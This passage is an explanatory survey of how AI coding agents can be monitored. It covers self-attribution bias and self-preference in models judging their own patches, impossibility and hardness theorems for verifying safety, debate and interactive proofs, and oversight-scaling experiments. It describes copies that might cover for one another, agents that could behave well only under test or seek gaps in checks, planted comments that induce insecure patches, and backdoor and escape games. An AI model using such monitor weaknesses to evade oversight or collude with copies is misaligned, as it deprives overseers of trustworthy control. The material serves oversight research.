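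A developer can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models accept both claims, they must share at least one error. A developer could ask each of two copies, in separate conversations, whether a patch is safe and whether it is unsafe. But this test can't detect the more worrying case, in which the copies share a false belief and apply it consistently.

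### A model judging its own conversation

The same model may judge a patch differently depending on where the patch appears in the conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested this with ten models, using three formats:

- In a fresh context, the patch appears in the user's message.
- In the same-turn format, the model writes the patch and rates it in a single reply.
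- In the previous-turn format, the patch appears as the model's earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating.

Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to rate the same action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents it as the model's own, as the last two formats do.

In one experiment, the models wrote patches for real software bugs and rated them for correctness, and automated tests showed which patches worked. Khullar and colleagues used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from faulty ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one. A perfect monitor scores 1, and one that guesses scores 0.5.

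GPT-5's ratings of its own patches had an AUROC of 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. The chance that it rated a faulty patch above a working one therefore rose from about 1 in 100 in a fresh context to 11 in 100 in the same-turn format. The ratings became less informative because GPT-5 raised its ratings of faulty patches more than those of working ones.

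The format alone doesn't explain the bias. Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches with an AUROC of 0.99 whether or not the conversation presented them as Claude's own work. The bias seems to depend on something the models detect in their own output, though nobody has yet identified the mechanism. Developers could easily miss this weakness if they test a monitor on stored patches by people or other models. The monitor may appear reliable in those tests, but then judge its own model's patches too leniently once deployed.

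The bias also affects judgements of safety. Khullar and colleagues planted comments in software that led models to write insecure patches. In one setting, the models were five times as likely to approve these patches when the conversation presented the patches as their own work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak was presented as its own action. Large shifts towards rating its own actions as riskier were five to ten times less common.

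In a fresh context, telling a model that it or another model had written the patch typically moved the average rating by less than half a point out of ten. Letting models reason longer didn't consistently reduce the bias.

Not every model shows this bias. When models rated the harmfulness of essays they hadn't written, presenting an essay as the model's own made Claude 3.5 Haiku slightly more lenient and Gemma 3 27B much harsher. The experiments used short, simple tasks, so the size of the effect in long agent sessions is unknown.

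People may use "self-monitoring" for both asking an agent to review its own work and asking a separate copy to review it, but the results give reason to treat the two differently. A follow-up question in the agent's own conversation takes little computation because the computer can reuse stored calculations. A fresh copy has to process the patch and the relevant history again, but it avoids most of the bias. The developer must tell the copy anything it needs to know, such as an earlier instruction not to edit the test files.

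The AUROC of 0.99 is also some of the best evidence that a copy can monitor a model. If a fresh copy shared all of GPT-5's blind spots, it could not have separated GPT-5's working patches from its faulty ones so well. However, the experiment counted a patch as working if it passed the tests, so the score does not measure whether the copy can catch faults that the tests miss, which are the faults a developer most needs a monitor to catch.

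If a model has goals its developer didn't intend, its copies might also deliberately cover for one another, and a fresh context wouldn't prevent this. Khullar and colleagues think the bias they found is unlikely to have the same cause.

### Whether a fresh copy prefers its own work

Even in a fresh context, a model may favour text that it wrote, which researchers call self-preference. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that models could recognise their own summaries and preferred them to others. A model may prefer its own work because that work is better, so later studies compared models' choices with known correct answers. They found that models still often chose their own answers when those answers were wrong.

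Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that this comparison has another flaw. A model that gets a question wrong will probably also struggle to judge answers to it, and may vote for a wrong answer whoever wrote it. They therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and measured the bias as how much more often the judge votes for its own wrong answer than for the other model's.

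On general-knowledge questions, Llama-3.1-8B voted for its own wrong answers 35.5 per cent of the time, only 0.3 percentage points more often than for other models' wrong answers. Llama-3.3-70B voted for its own wrong answers 65.4 per cent of the time and for others' about 42 per cent, a bias of 23.3 points. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, the judge's uncertainty explained an average of 89.6 per cent of the measured self-preference. In 44 per cent of the experiments, no bias remained or the judge was biased against its own answers. But the average also includes models with a substantial bias, and the remaining bias was often greatest in larger models.

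Later studies still find that models can be biased towards their own output. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had models judge whether code would pass particular tests, then ran the tests. They compared how often each judge wrongly passed its own code with how often it wrongly passed code by unrelated models. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to make this error with its own code. The ratio was about 6 for GPT-oss-120B and between 0.8 and 2.2 for the other ten judges. GPT-5's ratio is high partly because it was a very accurate judge overall. For example, a judge that wrongly passed only 1 per cent of other models' failures would have a ratio of 20 if it wrongly passed 20 per cent of its own.

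The copy may approve the agent's faulty patches because it prefers familiar text or because it misunderstands the problem in the same way. A model that misunderstands a problem may write the wrong code and then, for the same reason, expect it to pass. Rewriting a patch in another style might reduce a preference for familiar text, but it wouldn't correct a misunderstanding.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 medical questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing who had written them. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The difference ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Telling the judges which model wrote each answer reduced the average difference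 by only about 0.09 places, which fits Khullar and colleagues' finding that stated authorship has little effect.

Because every judge ranked the same answers, a model couldn't appear biased just by writing good ones. But the study had no independent standard of medical quality. A model with an unusual but correct view of a treatment would write an answer reflecting that view and rank it higher than the other judges did, which would look like bias.

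In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected people's preferences on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages and compared them with the choices of twelve judge models. In nine of the twelve cases where a judge belonged to the same family as the model that wrote an answer, it favoured its own family more than people and unrelated judges did. The bias was clearest for overall quality and for how natural the text sounded. The safety results are less conclusive because people rated the two answers as equally safe 95 per cent of the time.

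Replacing the copy with a different model doesn't necessarily remove the bias. Goel and colleagues found that nine judge models gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged that the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B was right more often than Llama-3.1-70B was, although the Llama model was more accurate.

A copy's bias also depends on how the developer uses it. Pombal and colleagues found much more self-preference when judges chose between two answers than when they checked one answer against specific criteria. A copy that checks each patch separately for particular faults should therefore be less biased than one that compares the agent's patch with another model's. A panel of judges from five model families reduced the bias further but didn't eliminate it.

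The most direct way to choose between a copy and another model as a monitor is to collect bad patches the agent has written and count how many each monitor misses in a fresh context. Testing on bad patches from other sources could make the copy look like a better monitor than it is.

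## Whether a weaker monitor can check an agent it cannot predict

A copy of the coding agent can follow the agent's work, even if it shares the agent's blind spots. The smaller, cheaper model that also watches the agent may be unable to write or predict the agent's patches. People face the same problem when they supervise a system more capable than they are. Pessimists argue, with support from theorems, that no monitor can establish that a sufficiently capable agent is safe. Optimists reply that checking work often takes much less ability than producing it.

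### Rice's theorem and the harming problem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program has a given non-trivial property of what it computes. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. "Never submits an unsafe patch" is such a property. The proof doesn't cover properties of how the code is written, such as having fewer than a hundred lines, which anyone can check by counting.

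The proof uses the halting theorem. Suppose a test could decide whether any program ever submits an unsafe patch. For any program T, we can write a new program that runs T and, if T finishes, submits an unsafe patch. The new program is unsafe exactly when T halts, so the test would reveal whether T halts, which no program can do in general. The same method works for any other non-trivial property. If a program that runs forever without output has the property, we choose a program q that lacks it, and vice versa. Testing a program that runs T and then behaves like q would again reveal whether T halts.

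Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, apply this construction to harm. Their version runs T and then carries out an instruction that harms people, so no program can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program will cause harm. They define containment as blocking an AI's actions when they would be harmful and allowing them otherwise. They argue that a superintelligent machine could run any program on any input, so nobody could compute when to block it. Rice's theorem also rules out a general test for whether a program is superintelligent.

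The theorem covers all programs, with no limit on how long they run, but a developer can choose to run only agents that stop. If the developer ends every run after an hour, T is no longer a problem, because anyone can find out what the agent outputs in that hour by running it in a sealed test environment. Alfonseca and colleagues reject such restrictions. They say formal verification works only for narrow classes of programs and inputs, while a superintelligence would need a general programming language and the state of the world as its input. But a time limit works in any programming language. A time limit doesn't settle whether the agent's output will do harm once it reaches the world, which may be very hard to predict. The proof doesn't address that difficulty either, because it assumes an instruction already known to be harmful.

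Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues against the proposal to build only systems that are finite and certain to halt. The argument uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no program can list all the statements of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. No program can therefore certify safety across all possible finite machines. However, a developer has only one system to check, and Gumbau Mezquita concedes that a verifier can in principle check one fixed finite system, even if this takes impractically long.

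Gumbau Mezquita replies that a general agent will modify itself, and that no algorithm can determine, for every system, whether it will still be safe after its next modification. This correctly applies Rice's theorem, but the developer doesn't need such an algorithm if each new version has to pass a check before it runs. Some versions may then fail the check or take too long to clear, and the agent will improve more slowly.

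The paper also claims that handing supervision to another AI cannot help, because any supervisor able to audit a general agent must itself be a general agent and so need its own supervisor. This assumption about auditing is false for at least some work. A program that checks mathematical proofs can audit a far more capable prover without being a general agent.

### Hardness results for neural networks

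A network of fixed size that reads inputs of limited length is a finite system, so Rice's theorem doesn't make its safety undecidable, but checking it may still take far too long. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) shows how to build an agent from any formula of true-or-false variables. The agent reads an assignment of values to the variables and acts safely exactly when the formula comes out true. It is safe on every input only if the formula is true under every assignment, and deciding whether that holds is coNP-complete. A single bad input proves the agent unsafe, but nobody knows a fast method that can confirm safety in every case.

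Yao adds that the result still holds if the developer tolerates some errors, but the theorem covers only tolerances below the error rate of an agent that fails on a single input. For an agent that reads 1,000 binary digits, that rate is one in 2^1000, or about one in 10^301. The theorem therefore doesn't support Yao's placement of a tolerance of one failure in a billion within the intractable region. About three billion random trials without a failure would give 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion, at least for inputs like those in the trials.

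Yao gives a good argument for why that last condition matters. Sorting programs with a bad worst case work well in practice because the worst case rarely turns up, but a capable agent pursuing the wrong goal might look for the rare cases in which the checks on it fail, or behave well only while it is being tested. Random trials would then be weak evidence of how it behaves in deployment. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, likewise considers worst-case analysis appropriate for anyone who wants a general guarantee, but accepts that these results don't make every restricted system hard to verify.

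Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can be even harder to verify. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) study the problem of deciding whether a simplified transformer accepts any input. Each attention step in this transformer looks at exactly one earlier or later position. If accepting an input stands for submitting an unsafe patch, this problem is the developer's question about certification. It is EXPSPACE-complete, which means that solving it in general takes memory that grows exponentially with the transformer's size.

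Guaranteeing how a transformer behaves on inputs of every length is provably very hard, because a small transformer can check whether its input correctly counts up to 2^(2^N), where the transformer's size grows only moderately with N. The shortest input it accepts may therefore be astronomically long. For N = 10, the count reaches 2^1024, a number with 309 digits. A deployed model never receives such an input because its context window, the maximum length of text it can read, is fixed. The developer needs a guarantee only for inputs that fit in the window. There are still far too many of those to test one by one, but the proof of extreme difficulty no longer applies.

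Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, combines results of this kind into a trilemma, arguing that no verifier can be sound (never certifying an unsafe system), complete (never rejecting a safe one) and fast, though any two are possible together. For models with fixed context windows and limited numerical precision, the argument relies on the fact that verifying even simple properties of a standard network is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as Boolean satisfiability.

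A second theorem in the paper is meant to hold even if those problems turn out to be easy. A fast verifier can test only finitely many inputs, and an unsafe system might agree with a safe one on all of them. Agarwal's example is a system that outputs 1 whenever its input, a number between 0 and 1, exceeds a threshold. The system counts as safe if the threshold is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those numbers, so a verifier that tests none of those inputs can't tell the safe system from the unsafe one.

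But the proof assumes that the verifier can only test inputs. A verifier that could read the system's single parameter would see whether it was 0.04 or 0.06. In an experiment, Agarwal trained a network with 32 hidden units to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a certain square, then used its weights to calculate a guaranteed minimum output for whole regions at a time. This method certified a region covering 49 per cent of the square, which contains infinitely many inputs, and returned "inconclusive" for regions of 64 per cent or more. Reading weights is much harder in a network with billions of them, but that difficulty is computational and doesn't come from the limits of finite testing.

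A monitor that uses little compute is often a filter that sees only a model's prompts or outputs. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), Ball, Gluch and colleagues prove under standard cryptographic assumptions that for some models, no efficient filter of this kind can separate harmful prompts or outputs from harmless ones. They conclude that safety requires access to a model's internals. They acknowledge that the models in their proofs may behave in contrived ways, so the result rules out an efficient filter that works for every model but doesn't show how well filters work on ordinary ones.

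### Blocking what the monitor cannot clear

Ball and colleagues require a filter to let innocent prompts through, and Alfonseca and colleagues require containment to allow harmless actions. Without such requirements, their impossibility results would not hold, because a monitor that blocks everything never lets harm through. A more useful monitor clears the patches it can show to be safe and blocks the rest. This monitor is sound and can be fast, but it is incomplete because it also blocks safe patches that it can't show to be safe.

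A monitor that blocks every patch it cannot show to be safe may also block safe patches. Suppose that 20 of the coding agent's next 1,000 patches are unsafe, and that the monitor can establish the safety of 600. It blocks the other 400, which include all 20 unsafe patches and 380 safe ones. The developer can discard all 400, or pay people to examine them instead of all 1,000. The theorems imply that a fast, sound monitor will sometimes block safe patches, but not how many. The number could be 380 or three, depending on the agent, the monitor and the kind of code.

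A developer can reduce the work of checking by having the agent write simpler code that a monitor can analyse, or by demanding guarantees only where failure would be serious. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment*, gives a mathematical reason for the second policy. When the number of possible situations is very large, any sample of practical size will include too few of the rare, high-loss ones. Nayebi therefore recommends focusing oversight on safety-critical situations instead of spreading it evenly. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) presents a related method, with formal guarantees, for overseeing deployed agents as they take a sequence of actions.

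### Predicting the winner without the moves

A spectator who couldn't guess a grandmaster's next move can still predict who will win. Chess players have Elo ratings, calculated from their past results. If the stronger player's rating is higher by D points, the weaker player's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. With a gap of 400 points, the weaker player can expect about 0.09 points a game and the stronger about 0.91. The formula doesn't mention a single move. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, make a similar observation about the board game Go. An amateur who watches two professionals play one game can estimate which is better, because the winner probably is, even though the amateur can't evaluate the moves.

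So a monitor that can't predict an agent's actions may still be able to predict their result. A developer might reasonably expect the coding agent to fix a bug without knowing how it will do so. But this assumes that the agent is trying to produce that result. If the agent were instead trying to get a bad patch past the monitor, the same reasoning would predict that it would succeed, and being able to forecast this from their ratings wouldn't help the monitor stop it.

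A chess referee has an easier task than a weaker player trying to predict a stronger one's moves. To confirm checkmate, the referee only needs to know the rules and look at the final position, however brilliant the play was. A weaker monitor's task would also be easier if it could check an agent's work in a similar way.

### Checking a proof that nobody could have predicted

Mathematics comes closest to this. In 2026 AI systems found proofs that few, if any, people could have foreseen, including the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis described earlier, and the proof checker Lean certified them. Lean applies fixed rules of logic to each step and accepts the proof only if every step follows. It can do this without modeling how the AI found the proof or predicting the next line. Legg's theorem sets a minimum size for a universal predictor, but not for a checker, which receives the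 finished work.

Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't require trusting the AI that wrote it, because even a deceptive prover would have to supply steps that follow from one another. But Lean can't determine whether the formal statement means what people think it means. Somebody has to read the statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

A developer could apply the same method to code by asking the agent to submit each patch with a proof that it meets a written specification. The monitor would run a proof checker and block any patch without a valid proof. This avoids Rice's theorem, because the agent has to find the proof and the monitor never has to decide whether an arbitrary program is safe. The specification can be hard to write, because a requirement like "does what the customer wanted" is harder to state formally than "never reads past the end of a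 list".

Yao's construction reveals another difficulty for a monitor that can only read what the agent submits. An input that makes a program fail is a short proof that the program is faulty, but there may be no short proof that a program has no faults. Computer scientists have found that a monitor can check more if it can also ask questions.

### Interactive proofs

In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that it doesn't trust. Suppose a colour-blind person holds two balls that look identical to them, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. The colour-blind person hides the balls behind their back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. The friend must say whether they were swapped. If the balls differ in colour, the friend is always right. If they don't, the friend can only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly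 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. Because the friend can't predict the coin, 20 correct answers make the colour-blind person almost certain that the balls differ, even though they can't see the difference.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes two of the best-known results in complexity theory that take this idea much further. By the theorem IP = PSPACE, a verifier running in time polynomial in the size of the problem can check the answer to any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if solving it takes exponentially long. By the PCP theorem, a prover can write out solutions so that a verifier learns something substantial about their correctness from only three randomly chosen bits.

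Both theorems need a task with an exact mathematical definition. They fail if the computation has to rely on a black box, a source of answers whose workings nobody can write down, such as human judgement. Nobody has a formula for whether a contract is fair or a patch does what the customer wanted, so a verifier can't use the algebraic methods behind these theorems to check an AI's claims about such things. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors therefore study a setting with two competing provers.

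### Debate

Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems debate before a human judge, each trying to win. A debater who makes a false claim can expect the other to expose it. The judge needs to understand only the final point in dispute, not the whole question.

The clearest example concerns the number of primes up to a trillion. Alice states the total and says how many of the primes lie in the lower half of the range. If the total is false, she must be wrong about at least one half, and Bob says which. Alice then divides that half in the same way. After about 40 rounds a single number remains, so the judge only has to add, subtract and check whether that number is prime. If Alice was honest from the start, Bob can't find a half in which she is wrong.

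Irving and colleagues prove that with perfect debaters and a polynomial-time judge, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class in the theorem about interactive proofs. Without debaters, the same judge can handle only problems that are easy to solve, and with a single written argument, only those whose solutions are easy to check. In a small experiment in the same paper, the judge was an image classifier that had to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels. When two debaters competed to choose the pixels, its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent.

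The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Bob has to know which half of the range contains Alice's error, which may require counting the primes himself. For real debaters, Irving and colleagues rely on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say only experiments can show whether this is true in a given setting.

Debate doesn't always expose a lie. In the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020, a dishonest debater divides an easy question into hard ones. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a number that is the product of two very large primes. Alice says that the number is prime. She divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Bob can use a fast test to show that the number isn't prime, so he knows that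 one of her claims is false. To say which, he would have to find a factor. No known method can do that in a reasonable time, so Alice wins although both debaters know she is lying.

The 2023 paper avoids the problem by requiring a complete argument. One debater writes out every step, the other points to a step that it disputes, and a person judges that step. The honest debater needs only a polynomial amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited power. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is, so a person might settle a dispute about a long contract by reading a few sentences. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved in Lean their main theorem about inconsistent human judges. The argument must be one that careful people could check in full, given enough time. For a large patch, the agent would have to document how and why every part of the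 code works.

The 2025 paper tries to avoid the need for the complete argument. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true and doesn't have to find the false one. Alice must then pick a probability that she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. Suppose she offers ten claims of which one is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a probability of 90 per cent. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she divides that claim in the same way, he will be off by about one point. Alice's reward depends on the size of Bob's error, so she gains very little from hiding the flaw.

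Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can beat a dishonest prover on average, with not much more computation than the prover uses. For an honest prover to win, two further conditions must hold:

- The prover must be able to answer every question into which its argument divides.
- The argument must be stable, so that small doubts about the individual claims add up to only a small doubt about the conclusion.

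In their example of a stable argument, two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. The conclusion that most studies support the drug would survive even if a sixth of all the studies were flawed. The chance that the conclusion is wrong is at most four times the chance that a given supporting study is flawed. If a conclusion instead needs all ten of its supporting claims, the factor is ten, and these factors multiply across the layers of an argument. Many mathematical proofs and computer programs resemble the second case, because one wrong step can ruin the result.

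If the only available arguments are unstable, the protocol rejects them, even the correct ones. It is then a more sophisticated version of the monitor that blocks whatever it can't clear. Stability is also hard to define properly. An earlier version of the paper defined it differently, and the main theorem was wrong until three of the authors found and corrected the mistake.

### Experiments with weaker monitors

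The theorems about debate concern ideal players, so they don't establish how well a real model can oversee a stronger one. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), experiments by Zachary Kenton and colleagues in 2024 found that weaker language models could judge stronger ones in some conditions, but not when the gap in ability was too large.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how the success of oversight changes with the difference in general ability between the overseer and its opponent. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to defeat oversight and the other tries to maintain it. They gave each model an Elo rating for each role and fitted curves relating these ratings to the model's general ability. From the curves, they calculated how often oversight would succeed against an opponent whose general rating was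 400 points higher.

| Game | The monitor's task | Success at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the hidden opponent in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice hidden behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

Debate did best, but a judge choosing between two sides at random would be right half the time. The trends are more encouraging. On three of Engels and colleagues' four question sets, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. The researchers expected the second result because any gain in persuasiveness helps both sides.

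The rate of 10 per cent for Backdoor Code is an extrapolation from two lines, one that rises quickly for the attackers and one that rises slowly for the monitors. The strongest model tested did not clearly win more than half its games against the weakest monitors. The attackers' line rose only because stronger models more often wrote a backdoor that worked, and their working backdoors were no harder to detect. If that remained true of still stronger models, the line would eventually flatten and the forecast would be too pessimistic.

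Engels and colleagues also considered oversight in stages, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. Every stage has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. If each of four stages succeeds 90 per cent of the time, all four succeed about 66 per cent of the time. The success rates in the table already assume the best number of stages, and they fall further as the gap grows.

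Monitoring can be hard even when the monitor is not the weaker model. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, had three OpenAI models, including GPT-5.4, judge security analyses by smaller open models. The judges saw the code, the analysis, its reasoning and a reference answer, and labelled each analysis "correct", "partly correct" or "incorrect". On the analyses by a 14-billion-parameter model, their majority verdict matched the human label 42 per cent of the time, whereas labelling every analysis "correct" would have matched it 53 per cent of the time.

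Across three analysed models, the judges labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. They unanimously accepted one model's false claim that a program reserved too little memory because a hidden character would make it measure a piece of text as too short. The instructions that copy the text stop at the same character, so the copies fit. When the researchers required quotations from the code as evidence, the judges accepted almost nothing. The judges all came from one company, so they may have shared errors. Two human experts agreed with each other moderately well, which suggests that the task was difficult but feasible.

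The same paper includes a small test of an easier question, whether a hint from an authority had changed a model's answer. A monitor was right in every case, and so was a simple rule that used only the final answer, not the reasoning.

### Which tasks have checkable answers

These results suggest sorting tasks by what a monitor can confirm without matching the agent's ability.

| Task | What a weaker monitor can check | What it may miss |
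|---|---|---|
| Prove a stated theorem | Every step, with a proof checker | A statement that doesn't mean what people intended |
| Report a fault in a program | Whether the given input causes the failure | Other faults |
| Write a patch that passes certain tests | The test results | Faults that the tests don't cover |
| Draft a long contract | A clause that a rival debater disputes | A flaw that no debater can locate |
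| Analyse a program's security | Claims that someone can test by running the code | Plausible reasoning about code that nobody has run |
| Propose a business plan | Its arithmetic and its stated facts | Its effects on people |

The coding agent's work falls into several of these rows. A weak monitor can run the tests on a patch and confirm any fault that another model reports. If the agent supplies a proof that the patch never reads outside its own memory, the monitor can verify it. The monitor can't check in the same way that the patch does nothing its users would object to, because no specification covers that.

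The last row of the table is the hardest case. Ball and colleagues give the example of a plan that cuts a company's costs by subtly recommending that it exclude certain clients. Every figure in such a plan could be right. They argue that in some cases the only way to judge how harmful an action would be is to carry it out. A monitor that can't clear such a plan can still block it, but the company may then lose a good plan and never learn that it was good.
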